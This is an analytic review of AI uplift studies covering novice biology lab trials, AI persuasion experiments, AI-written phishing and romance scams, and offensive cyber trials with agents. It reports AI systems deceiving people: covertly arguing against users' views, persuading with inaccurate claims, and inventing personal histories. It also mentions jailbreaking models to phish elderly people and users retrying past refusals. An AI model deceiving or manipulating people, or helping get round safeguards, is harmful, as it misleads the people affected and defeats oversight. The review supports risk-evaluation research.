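Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without access grew more confident that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work. But we can't tell from this whether the models gave bad answers or people asked bad questions.

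The trial therefore offers only weak evidence that poor use held people back. It measured how much people used the models, but the quality of their questions may matter more. Everyone's training was also general and did not cover the study's tasks. Righetti points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what more practised people could do.

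### Wrong choices in the cloning task

The evidence for bad advice is more specific, and most of it comes from molecular cloning, the only task in which the model group did worse than the control group. Participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them before starting the laboratory work. They could make both choices correctly at a computer, so a good model should have been especially useful. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that participants struggled with cloning because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

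The trial's original figures suggested that these mistakes did little harm. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the researchers recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the correct DNA, so it looked as if most people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found a problem with this reading. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The team therefore checked participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces but joined them in a way that could not work.

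| Model group, cloning task | Original coding | After checking notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

By this count, of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 made a choice that could not have worked, and 17 made a workable choice but did not produce the correct DNA. More people made mistakes they could have avoided at a computer than failed in the laboratory with the right materials.

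The recount also weakens one of the trial's measures of partial progress. The researchers compared the groups on 22 steps, including "Requested the correct materials." A participant could pass that step by requesting extra pieces without knowing which were right.

### How far to trust the 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%". They are cautious because the 29 people with a workable choice were not a random sample of participants. Whatever helped them choose correctly, such as patience or a habit of checking the model's answers, may also have helped them in the laboratory. The trial offers some support for this. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The people who chose wrongly might therefore have done worse than 41% even with the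 right materials.

Using the last attempt adds uncertainty. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly, which would make the hands-on stage look easier than it was. But someone who found the right combination in the final week would count as a hands-on failure even if they had only run out of time. The sample is also small, with 12 successes among 29 people, so the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

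A rough calculation shows how much the wrong choices could have affected the trial's result. Suppose that a better model had given all 31 people who chose wrongly a workable choice, and that they had accepted it:

| Success rate of those 31 people | Successes in the model group | Ratio to control group's 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 |
| 21%, half the rate of the other 29 | About 18 of 77 (24%) | 1.3 |
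| 41%, the same as the other 29 | About 25 of 77 (32%) | 1.75 |

Better advice on this one decision could therefore have given the model group a moderate advantage in cloning instead of a slight disadvantage. Even in the best case, two-thirds of the group would have failed.

The calculation leaves the control group's results unchanged, because those people would not have had the better model. To learn whether the models of 2025 made people's choices better or worse, researchers would need to compare both groups' notebooks in the same way. If people with only the internet chose wrongly just as often, the models neither improved nor worsened the decision. The notebooks also cannot show how many of the 31 people were following a model's advice. The frequent wrong advice in the conversations is better evidence on that point.

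### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The recount doesn't rule out hands-on skill as an obstacle. Virus production may be a better test of that skill, because participants were given the DNA and had fewer decisions to plan. Among those who qualified to attempt it by succeeding at cell culture, only 14 of 53 in the model group and 9 of 42 in the control group produced enough virus. Poor technique probably explains many of the failures, but some people qualified so late that they had little time left.

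Scholars disagree about how much protection this kind of difficulty provides. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued for SecureBio that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different things. Some of it is physical skill, some is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and some exists only in the shared practices of a team. Jia and her co-authors rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

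| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as using a pipette | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the judgement needed for the last of these is a real barrier to novices, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. In their view, security experts who count on inexperience to stop attackers are assuming that attackers lack skills that people can learn fairly quickly. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition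 each year, and that some amateurs work in community laboratories or at home.

These examples show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers. Active Site's control group is better evidence that novices can learn basic techniques by themselves, because its members had no supervision and no AI. Half had passed the pipetting test after about three days, although some had used pipettes before. Their cell culture results also fit the claim, but few went on to succeed at cloning or virus production.

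Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, makes the opposing case in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Drawing on archives and interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes, she argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is acquiring specialised knowledge, which is hard to transfer between people and places. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a team needs experience as well as instructions. Secrecy makes that experience harder to gain, because people who are hiding their work can't freely discuss problems and learn from one another. Kathleen Vogel, who served on the advisory board of Active Site's trial, also emphasises the social side of laboratory knowledge in her work on biological threats.

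The two sides are partly discussing different projects. Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes that tried to develop usable weapons, often with trained staff and government money, while Jia and colleagues ask what it takes to produce a pathogen. The main question is whether producing one would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If it would, the failures of large weapons programmes are less reassuring, because an attacker could skip much of what made those programmes difficult. If an attacker also needs to produce the pathogen in quantity, keep it stable and spread it effectively, a novice who has learned basic techniques is still far from having a weapon. Active Site's trial covered only the work of producing a virus, and it used a harmless one.

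Researchers also disagree about what expertise a model can replace. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. A novice may or may not be able to carry out that guidance, but models are most likely to supply the kinds of tacit knowledge that people could write down. A model can't give someone manual skill, but it might diagnose a failed experiment, which takes people years to learn, if the user can describe or photograph what went wrong.

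The trial's results do not fit the simplest version of the hands-on explanation, in which models help with knowledge but not with technique. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs that models helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge, most clearly in cell culture. Cloning, which has a large computational step, showed no benefit. This is the opposite of what we would expect if technique were the only obstacle, although the differences are too uncertain to establish this pattern.

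Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. A lack of basic technique is unlikely to explain this. Experiments take time however good the advice is, and models still make some practical decisions badly.

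### Are newer models better advisers?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found in the 2025 conversations. Newer models also handle poor prompts much better, which matters for novices, who may leave out a sequence or fail to explain what they are trying to make. If a model can infer what the user needs from a badly written question, bad advice and poor use both become smaller obstacles. The team concludes that future trials could find greater uplift.

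The cloning decision had a correct answer that a model could work out from the sequences. Much laboratory advice is less clear-cut. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received the records available at the time and had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria.

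Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show the agents had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a novice would not know which detail to mention. So even the models of late 2026 may give experts better advice than they give beginners. The score is imperfect because it compares each answer with the laboratory's actual decision, and another choice might have been just as sensible.

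Uploading images could also become more useful as models get better at reading them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. A novice who sent a photograph of failing cells to a 2026 model might get a better answer than a participant did in 2025, so the trial's finding of no link between uploading images and success may not apply to newer models.

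### Replaying old conversations on new models

Transcript replay has shown, without new participants, that newer models avoid the old mistakes. Researchers can take a question that a novice asked in 2025, give it to a 2026 model with the same background information, and check whether the answer would have worked. This method falls between a benchmark and an uplift trial because the questions come from real novices, with all their omissions and misunderstandings, but no person acts on the new answers.

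Replay is much faster than a trial, and researchers can repeat it whenever a developer releases a model. Because every model gets the same questions, a difference between the models' answers can't come from differences between users.

The method works best for a single question. Once the new model gives a different answer, the rest of the old conversation no longer fits, because the participant's next message was a reply to the old answer. The new model might also ask for a missing detail, which would be the most useful response, but no participant is there to provide it. Researchers can keep the old conversation up to each later question, but then the new model has to work from a conversation that contains the old model's mistakes. They can also let another model play the participant, but simulated users have been poor substitutes for real people.

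The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. If researchers replay only the decisions on which older models failed, newer models can hardly do worse, and some would do better by luck. Replaying a random sample of conversations, including those in which the older models were right, would give a fairer comparison and reveal any new mistakes.

Even a perfect replay could not show how people would have reacted to better answers. Some might have rejected a correct recommendation, particularly if another model disagreed with it. Others might have accepted it but still failed in the laboratory, or saved enough time to make several more attempts. The calculation for the 31 people who chose wrongly depends on these reactions.

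Researchers could test some of these explanations without running another eight-week trial. They could give new novices the cloning decision, randomly assign them to a 2025 or 2026 model, and record which materials each person chose. This would show whether better advice leads to better choices, but only laboratory work could show how many of those choices succeed.

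## Are human participants needed outside biology?

In a laboratory trial, the participants stand in for attackers, who have to carry out a model's advice at a lab bench. In a study of persuasion or fraud, they stand in for victims, who might change their minds or fall for a trick. In a cyberattack, the model may do nearly all of the work itself, so it is less clear that a trial with human attackers measures the danger.

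### AI against skilled persuaders

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does, so researchers can't measure it without a person to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers randomly matched each person with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that talked about a neutral subject. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

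| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, but AI beat them by 4.6 points. That lead is the closest measure of uplift in these experiments, because someone who wants to change opinions could hire skilled people instead of using a model.

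AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who saw more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

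The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations.

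Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly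 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

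The covert effect may be small because the policy rarely came up, or because an argument persuades less in the middle of a conversation about something else. Timing may also matter, since the open conversation's effect had little time to fade if people answered the survey soon afterward.

A panel that rated the chatbot's messages could not have predicted the gap between 1 point and 21. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Ratings provide evidence only about acceptance, because raters read whatever researchers give them. They might give an argument the same mark whether it came from a debate or from a chat about something else. The users in the experiment decided what to talk about, how long to continue and how much attention to pay.

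A campaign's reach can matter more than the model's persuasiveness. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation that shifts their agreement by 13 points. The average across all voters then moves by 0.26 points. If only 1.9 points of the shift remain several months later, the average has moved by 0.04 points. Doubling the campaign's reach would move the average as much as doubling the model's persuasiveness. No test of the model can measure how many people a campaign will reach.

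### Scores without a person to persuade

Ratings may not reliably measure even acceptance. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), ratings of how effective a message seems may overstate its real effect, partly because people are answering hypothetical questions or giving the answer that makes them look best.

Ratings can also understate how persuasive a model is. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on the kind of arguments people post in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers when OpenAI paid contractors to rate the arguments, and at about the 98th percentile for minds changed when researchers in Zurich covertly posted its arguments in the forum. The live accounts also invented personal histories, so the gap doesn't come only from how persuasion was measured.

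Using a language model as the judge adds another source of error. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgments with online discussions in which people confirmed that a reply had changed their view. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for both. But new content and assertive language swayed people more than models, and models gave too much weight to formatting and signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals.

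Automated tests of persuasion often rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published methods on the same 15 models. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Refusals were part of the reason, since a model that declines to manipulate someone scores zero for persuasion. Automated tests are clearly useful for studying dangerous kinds of manipulation that researchers could not ethically try on people.

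Even with human participants, a trial's result depends on what researchers measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and four co-authors measured both opinions and actions, and found that AI's effects on the two could be uncorrelated. Researchers who measure only opinions might therefore misidentify the most dangerous model.

Some writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the models. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's, despite its wins in experiments. The lack of visible effects is only moderate evidence that AI persuasion is weak, because a successful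 covert campaign would be hard to detect. The eight-week experiment suggests another plausible reason for the lack of visible effects, that people seldom give a chatbot the chance to argue with them.

### Fraud with real recipients

Fraud also depends on how a victim responds, and researchers can sometimes observe the response directly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a harmful link, to 101 people from university communities. The links in the study were harmless, and participants had agreed to receive marketing emails but did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email:

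| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent automatically by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking it | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 70%, and AI could have been noticeably better or worse. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system personalised each message.

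The researchers suggest that the true click rates could be higher because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up. But they counted a click as activity, so leaving out inactive people would remove only people who didn't click, which would exaggerate the rate.

AI helps a skilled fraudster more by lowering costs than by making emails more convincing. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to prepare a personalised email by hand, while the automated system prepared one for about four cents. Even if AI-written emails were no more convincing than an expert's, a criminal could send a thousand for about $40. A trial that reported only click rates would show no uplift over the experts.

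In the newer *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom (11%) clicked. No one received human-written emails for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written messages can fool some older adults but doesn't measure how much AI adds. Both the recipients and the messages differed from those in the earlier study, so the lower click rate doesn't mean that models had become less convincing.

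A person who clicks also does not necessarily lose money. One participant who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers about a recent real scam in which the bank prevented a loss by declining the payment.

Longer frauds depend on trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then push them towards fake investments. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

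That result is suggestive but far from firm. A paired test would give a P value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many participants agreed to both requests. The two partners recommended different kinds of app, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and were probably less skilled than practised criminals.

Replacing the recipients with a model is cheaper, and Meta did this in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Models tried to trick a simulated victim, and another model graded the attempts. Its grades correlated closely with those of four human evaluators (0.89). However, the evaluators were grading conversations, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Their agreement with the model suggests that a model can replace a human grader, but grading is easier than predicting whether a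 victim would fall for the scam. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

### Trials with human attackers

Wan and colleagues at Meta tested whether an AI model helps people hack. They asked 62 volunteers from within the company to attempt capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Volunteers with the Llama 3 405B model did not complete significantly more of the attack than volunteers with only search engines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same result for novices and experts. Success varied so much between individuals that the trial could have detected only a large effect.

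*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of newer models, run by RAND and commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Completion rates generally did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

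Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those completion rates are weak evidence of how much the models helped. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, which resembles the early progress that people with models made in Active Site's laboratory trial. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant.

Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

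A hacking contest provides contrary evidence about who benefits from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI use was associated with large gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones. But the organisers did not assign AI at random, and teams that adopt agents may differ from teams that don't. RAND's trial is better evidence about novices, though the difference it found between novices and technical participants could be due to chance.

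### When the model can do the whole task

RAND's trial went out of date quickly. Four weeks after RAND published it, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had retested the same challenges with Claude Code, which lets a model run commands and act on the results instead of only giving advice. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for a total of less than $20, whereas participants in RAND's trial had eight hours. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

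The retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so it can't show how much each contributed. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. And RAND's researchers, rather than novices, started the agents. These reservations are fairly small compared with the size of the change, since most people in the trial had failed the harder challenges entirely.

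Other evidence supports this. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length more than triples in eight months, roughly the time between the newest chatbots in RAND's trial and the agents in the retest. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

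These results support a serious objection to relying on human participants. If a model can do the whole task, a trial with unskilled users may mostly measure how badly they use it, while a test of the model alone measures what an attacker could achieve by letting it work on its own. Someone who read only RAND's trial in May 2026 would have concluded that public models gave novices little help with difficult attacks, even though agents that could complete those attacks were already on sale.

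The user matters less when an agent carries out the steps. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of handling each step properly when a chatbot gives advice. Even if the advice is perfect, they complete five independent steps only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If an agent carries out all five steps, the same person might only need to start the agent correctly. Their chance of success is then 80% of the agent's own success rate, so testing the agent alone gives a good estimate of how often the person would succeed.

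### What still depends on people

The main reply is that cybercrime involves more than breaking into a system. An attacker also has to choose a target worth attacking, get access to a capable model, pay for it, turn the break-in into money or damage, and avoid being caught. A capture-the-flag challenge supplies the target and has nobody defending it, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an attacker could overcome these obstacles.

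Criminal organisations offer some evidence that people still matter. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people, many of them trafficking victims, who had worked inside romance-baiting operations. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% made contact with victims and built trust, and the researchers think models could take over much of this work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily. But senior specialists still handled the final stage, in which victims hand over large sums, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

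Cost was another barrier to replacing people, since forced labour was still cheaper than using the models. Prices and criminals' confidence in automation can both change quickly, so the present division of work between people and models may not last.

The reply doesn't justify trials like RAND's, however, because the participants in that trial did not choose targets, find money or avoid the police either. To be better than a model-only test, a trial with human attackers would have to include the parts of the crime that still need people, and several of those would be illegal or very hard to simulate. We may learn more about these parts from interviews with insiders and records of real attacks than from any trial.

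Evasion is easier to test, but testing it requires defenders as participants. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests are more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They would also account for defenders' use of AI, which current testing misses. If a model helps both sides, its success against an undefended system overstates how much more damage attackers will do.

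### Choosing between the two kinds of test

A model-only test is enough to show that a task is within an attacker's reach if the test includes every obstacle that could stop the attacker and an ordinary user can set the model to work without special skill. To calculate uplift from the score, researchers also need to know how often people succeed without the model. On RAND's harder challenges, almost nobody succeeded, whether they used chatbots or no AI, so nearly all of the agents' success counts as new capability for people at that level.

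Human participants are necessary when the outcome is a change in a person, when a person has to do part of the work, or when someone can respond to the attack. Including them is sufficient only if the trial gives them realistic tools and a realistic setting. RAND's participants had chatbots but no agents, and Hackenburg's participants had a reason to keep talking that most chatbot users lack.

| Kind of misuse | Whom a study needs | What they add |
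|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | People who might change their minds | Whether they engage, agree and act |
| Phishing and fraud | Recipients | Whether they trust the message and comply |
| Attack on an undefended system | Possibly nobody | – |
| Attack on a defended system | Defenders | Whether they notice and stop it |
| Manual laboratory work | Novices or trained scientists | Whether they can carry out the advice |

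Some biology tasks are done entirely on a computer, and on these Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models often scored below the models alone. If an agent can complete such a task from a simple request, a model-only test is probably the better measure, and a trial with novices would understate the danger. Physical tasks are different for now because a person has to do them, and novices in Active Site's trial often failed.

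Automation could change where human participants are needed. If a laboratory's robots could carry out an agent's instructions, a user's poor technique would no longer protect against misuse. Researchers could then connect an agent to such a laboratory, give it a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and count how often it succeeded. As long as some steps still had to be done by a person, a trial could cover only those steps and would be shorter than a trial of the whole procedure.

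People would still control access to the laboratory. An attacker would need to pay for the work, obtain materials, pass any customer checks and collect the product. The most useful participants might then be the staff who review orders, and the trial would measure how often they noticed something wrong.

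## How should an uplift trial be designed and read?

Researchers have to make several design choices in an uplift trial, and these choices can change the result. Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what problems they had met and how they would solve them. The team had approached 53 people. Only one of the 16 who agreed worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

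The paper groups the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. A trial has construct validity if its task and comparison represent what researchers want to learn about. It has internal validity if access to the model caused the difference between the groups, and external validity if the result carries over to other people and settings. Paskov and colleagues regard only one of the nine problems, models that change during a study, as new to AI. They note that the other eight also occur in fields such as medicine and economics, but consider the usual remedies inadequate for four of them.

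### The task and the comparison

Researchers have to choose a task and usually a route to completing it, which threatens construct validity because an attacker could take many other routes. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Fixing the route probably makes a trial understate uplift, because an attacker would look for the route on which the model helped most, while participants have to follow the one they are given.

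Interviewees suggested that organisations build a shared library of tasks, so that different trials cover different parts of the problem. They also recommended measuring separate steps and asking specialists before the trial how well the task represents the real one. Active Site worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Recording such judgements in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

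McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, also interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Many doubted that writing a plan was a realistic proxy for an attack. But written tasks let participants choose their own route, while a laboratory trial may have the equipment for only one.

The control group needs as much thought as the task, especially now that search engines show AI-written answers. Interviewees recommended that researchers state which existing tools they are comparing the model with, and that the field agree on standard control groups for common kinds of study.

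Comparing each model with the one before it creates another risk, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each raised the success rate by 30%, no single comparison would look alarming, but the final rate would be 3.7 times the original (1.3⁵). A trial with two control groups, one without AI and one with the previous model, would measure both the latest increase and the total increase, but it would need about 50% more participants.

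Researchers usually restrict both groups in other ways. Active Site's participants could not email anyone or post questions online, which helped isolate the effect of the models. Critics argue that a real novice would ask people for help, so both groups should have every realistic tool and differ only in access to the model. That would make the trial more realistic, but strangers could then give the control group AI-written answers.

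### Novices or experts?

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students, professionals or specialists, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. This difference threatens external validity, and cost can make the problem worse. One interviewee, for example, studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Paying participants can make them somewhat more like determined attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a reasonable hourly wage with bonuses for reaching milestones. They also warn against relying on an AI company's own employees, who may have more technical skill than many attackers, or on people with security clearances, who may know more about the subject.

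Researchers disagree about whether to study novices at all. Novices are easier to recruit, and there are far more of them. If one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, a country of 300 million people would have 300 would-be attackers, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. The biologists would add as much danger as everyone else only if each attacker among them were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed. A gap that large could be realistic. If a novice's chance of success were one in 100,000, a biologist's would need to be only 1.5%.

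Critics of novice trials argue that trained people would reach dangerous ability first, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may lack only one or two pieces of a project. By the time a trial finds large uplift among novices, trained people may have had dangerous help for a long time. Some past attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

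Part of the disagreement comes from treating ability and uplift as the same thing. Trained people start closer to a dangerous level of ability, so a small improvement could take them past it, but a model doesn't necessarily improve their chances more than a novice's. Becker, Rush and colleagues note in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that studies of AI at work tend to find larger gains among less experienced people. A trial of trained people would give an earlier warning, while a trial of novices would show whether the danger had spread to a much larger group. Anthropic's CB-1 threat model concerns a group between the two, people with something like an undergraduate science degree.

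Experts are harder to study because their abilities vary widely. A biologist three years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory are both experts, and in a small trial one group could easily get more of the stronger people. Some critics therefore propose a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it, and researchers compare the two results. Half the experts use the model for the first task and half for the second.

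If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, a crossover trial needs only (1 − r) ÷ 2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts in a crossover trial would give the same precision as 100 split into separate groups. It is difficult to find two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that what people learn from the model on one does not help them with the other.

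### Skill with AI and models that change

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Results from people new to AI may therefore not apply to experienced users. The comparison between groups can also mislead if one happens to contain more skilled users.

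Researchers can measure this skill before the trial, balance it between the groups, adjust for it afterwards or train everyone. McCaslin and colleagues favour training both groups, because lessons given only to the model group might also teach its members some biology. Active Site's team avoided this problem by training everyone before the random assignment. Most of the researchers McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that a trial measuring the most a model could help should use people who were trained or already familiar with AI. Some had also seen participants rely on the model so much that they forgot to search the web.

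Developers may also update the model or its safeguards, sometimes without announcing it. One interviewee saw a model start refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result covers more than one version of the product. If participants have different versions at the same time, it becomes unclear what the trial is testing.

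Interviewees wanted developers to label every model version clearly and to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but a real user would switch to a better model as soon as one came out. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them to make their trial more realistic. Either choice is defensible for a long trial, as long as researchers record which version each person used and when.

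### Control participants who use AI anyway

Keeping the control group away from the treatment is usually harder in an uplift trial than in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot and participants can pass on what they learned from one. Both problems threaten internal validity, usually by making uplift look smaller. If a quarter of the control group secretly used a model and got its full benefit, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.5.

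Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, keeping the groups apart and holding an "amnesty" after the study, where participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Active Site's team used most of these technical controls and put the two groups in separate rooms. Generous bonuses make the rules harder to enforce by giving participants more reason to cheat.

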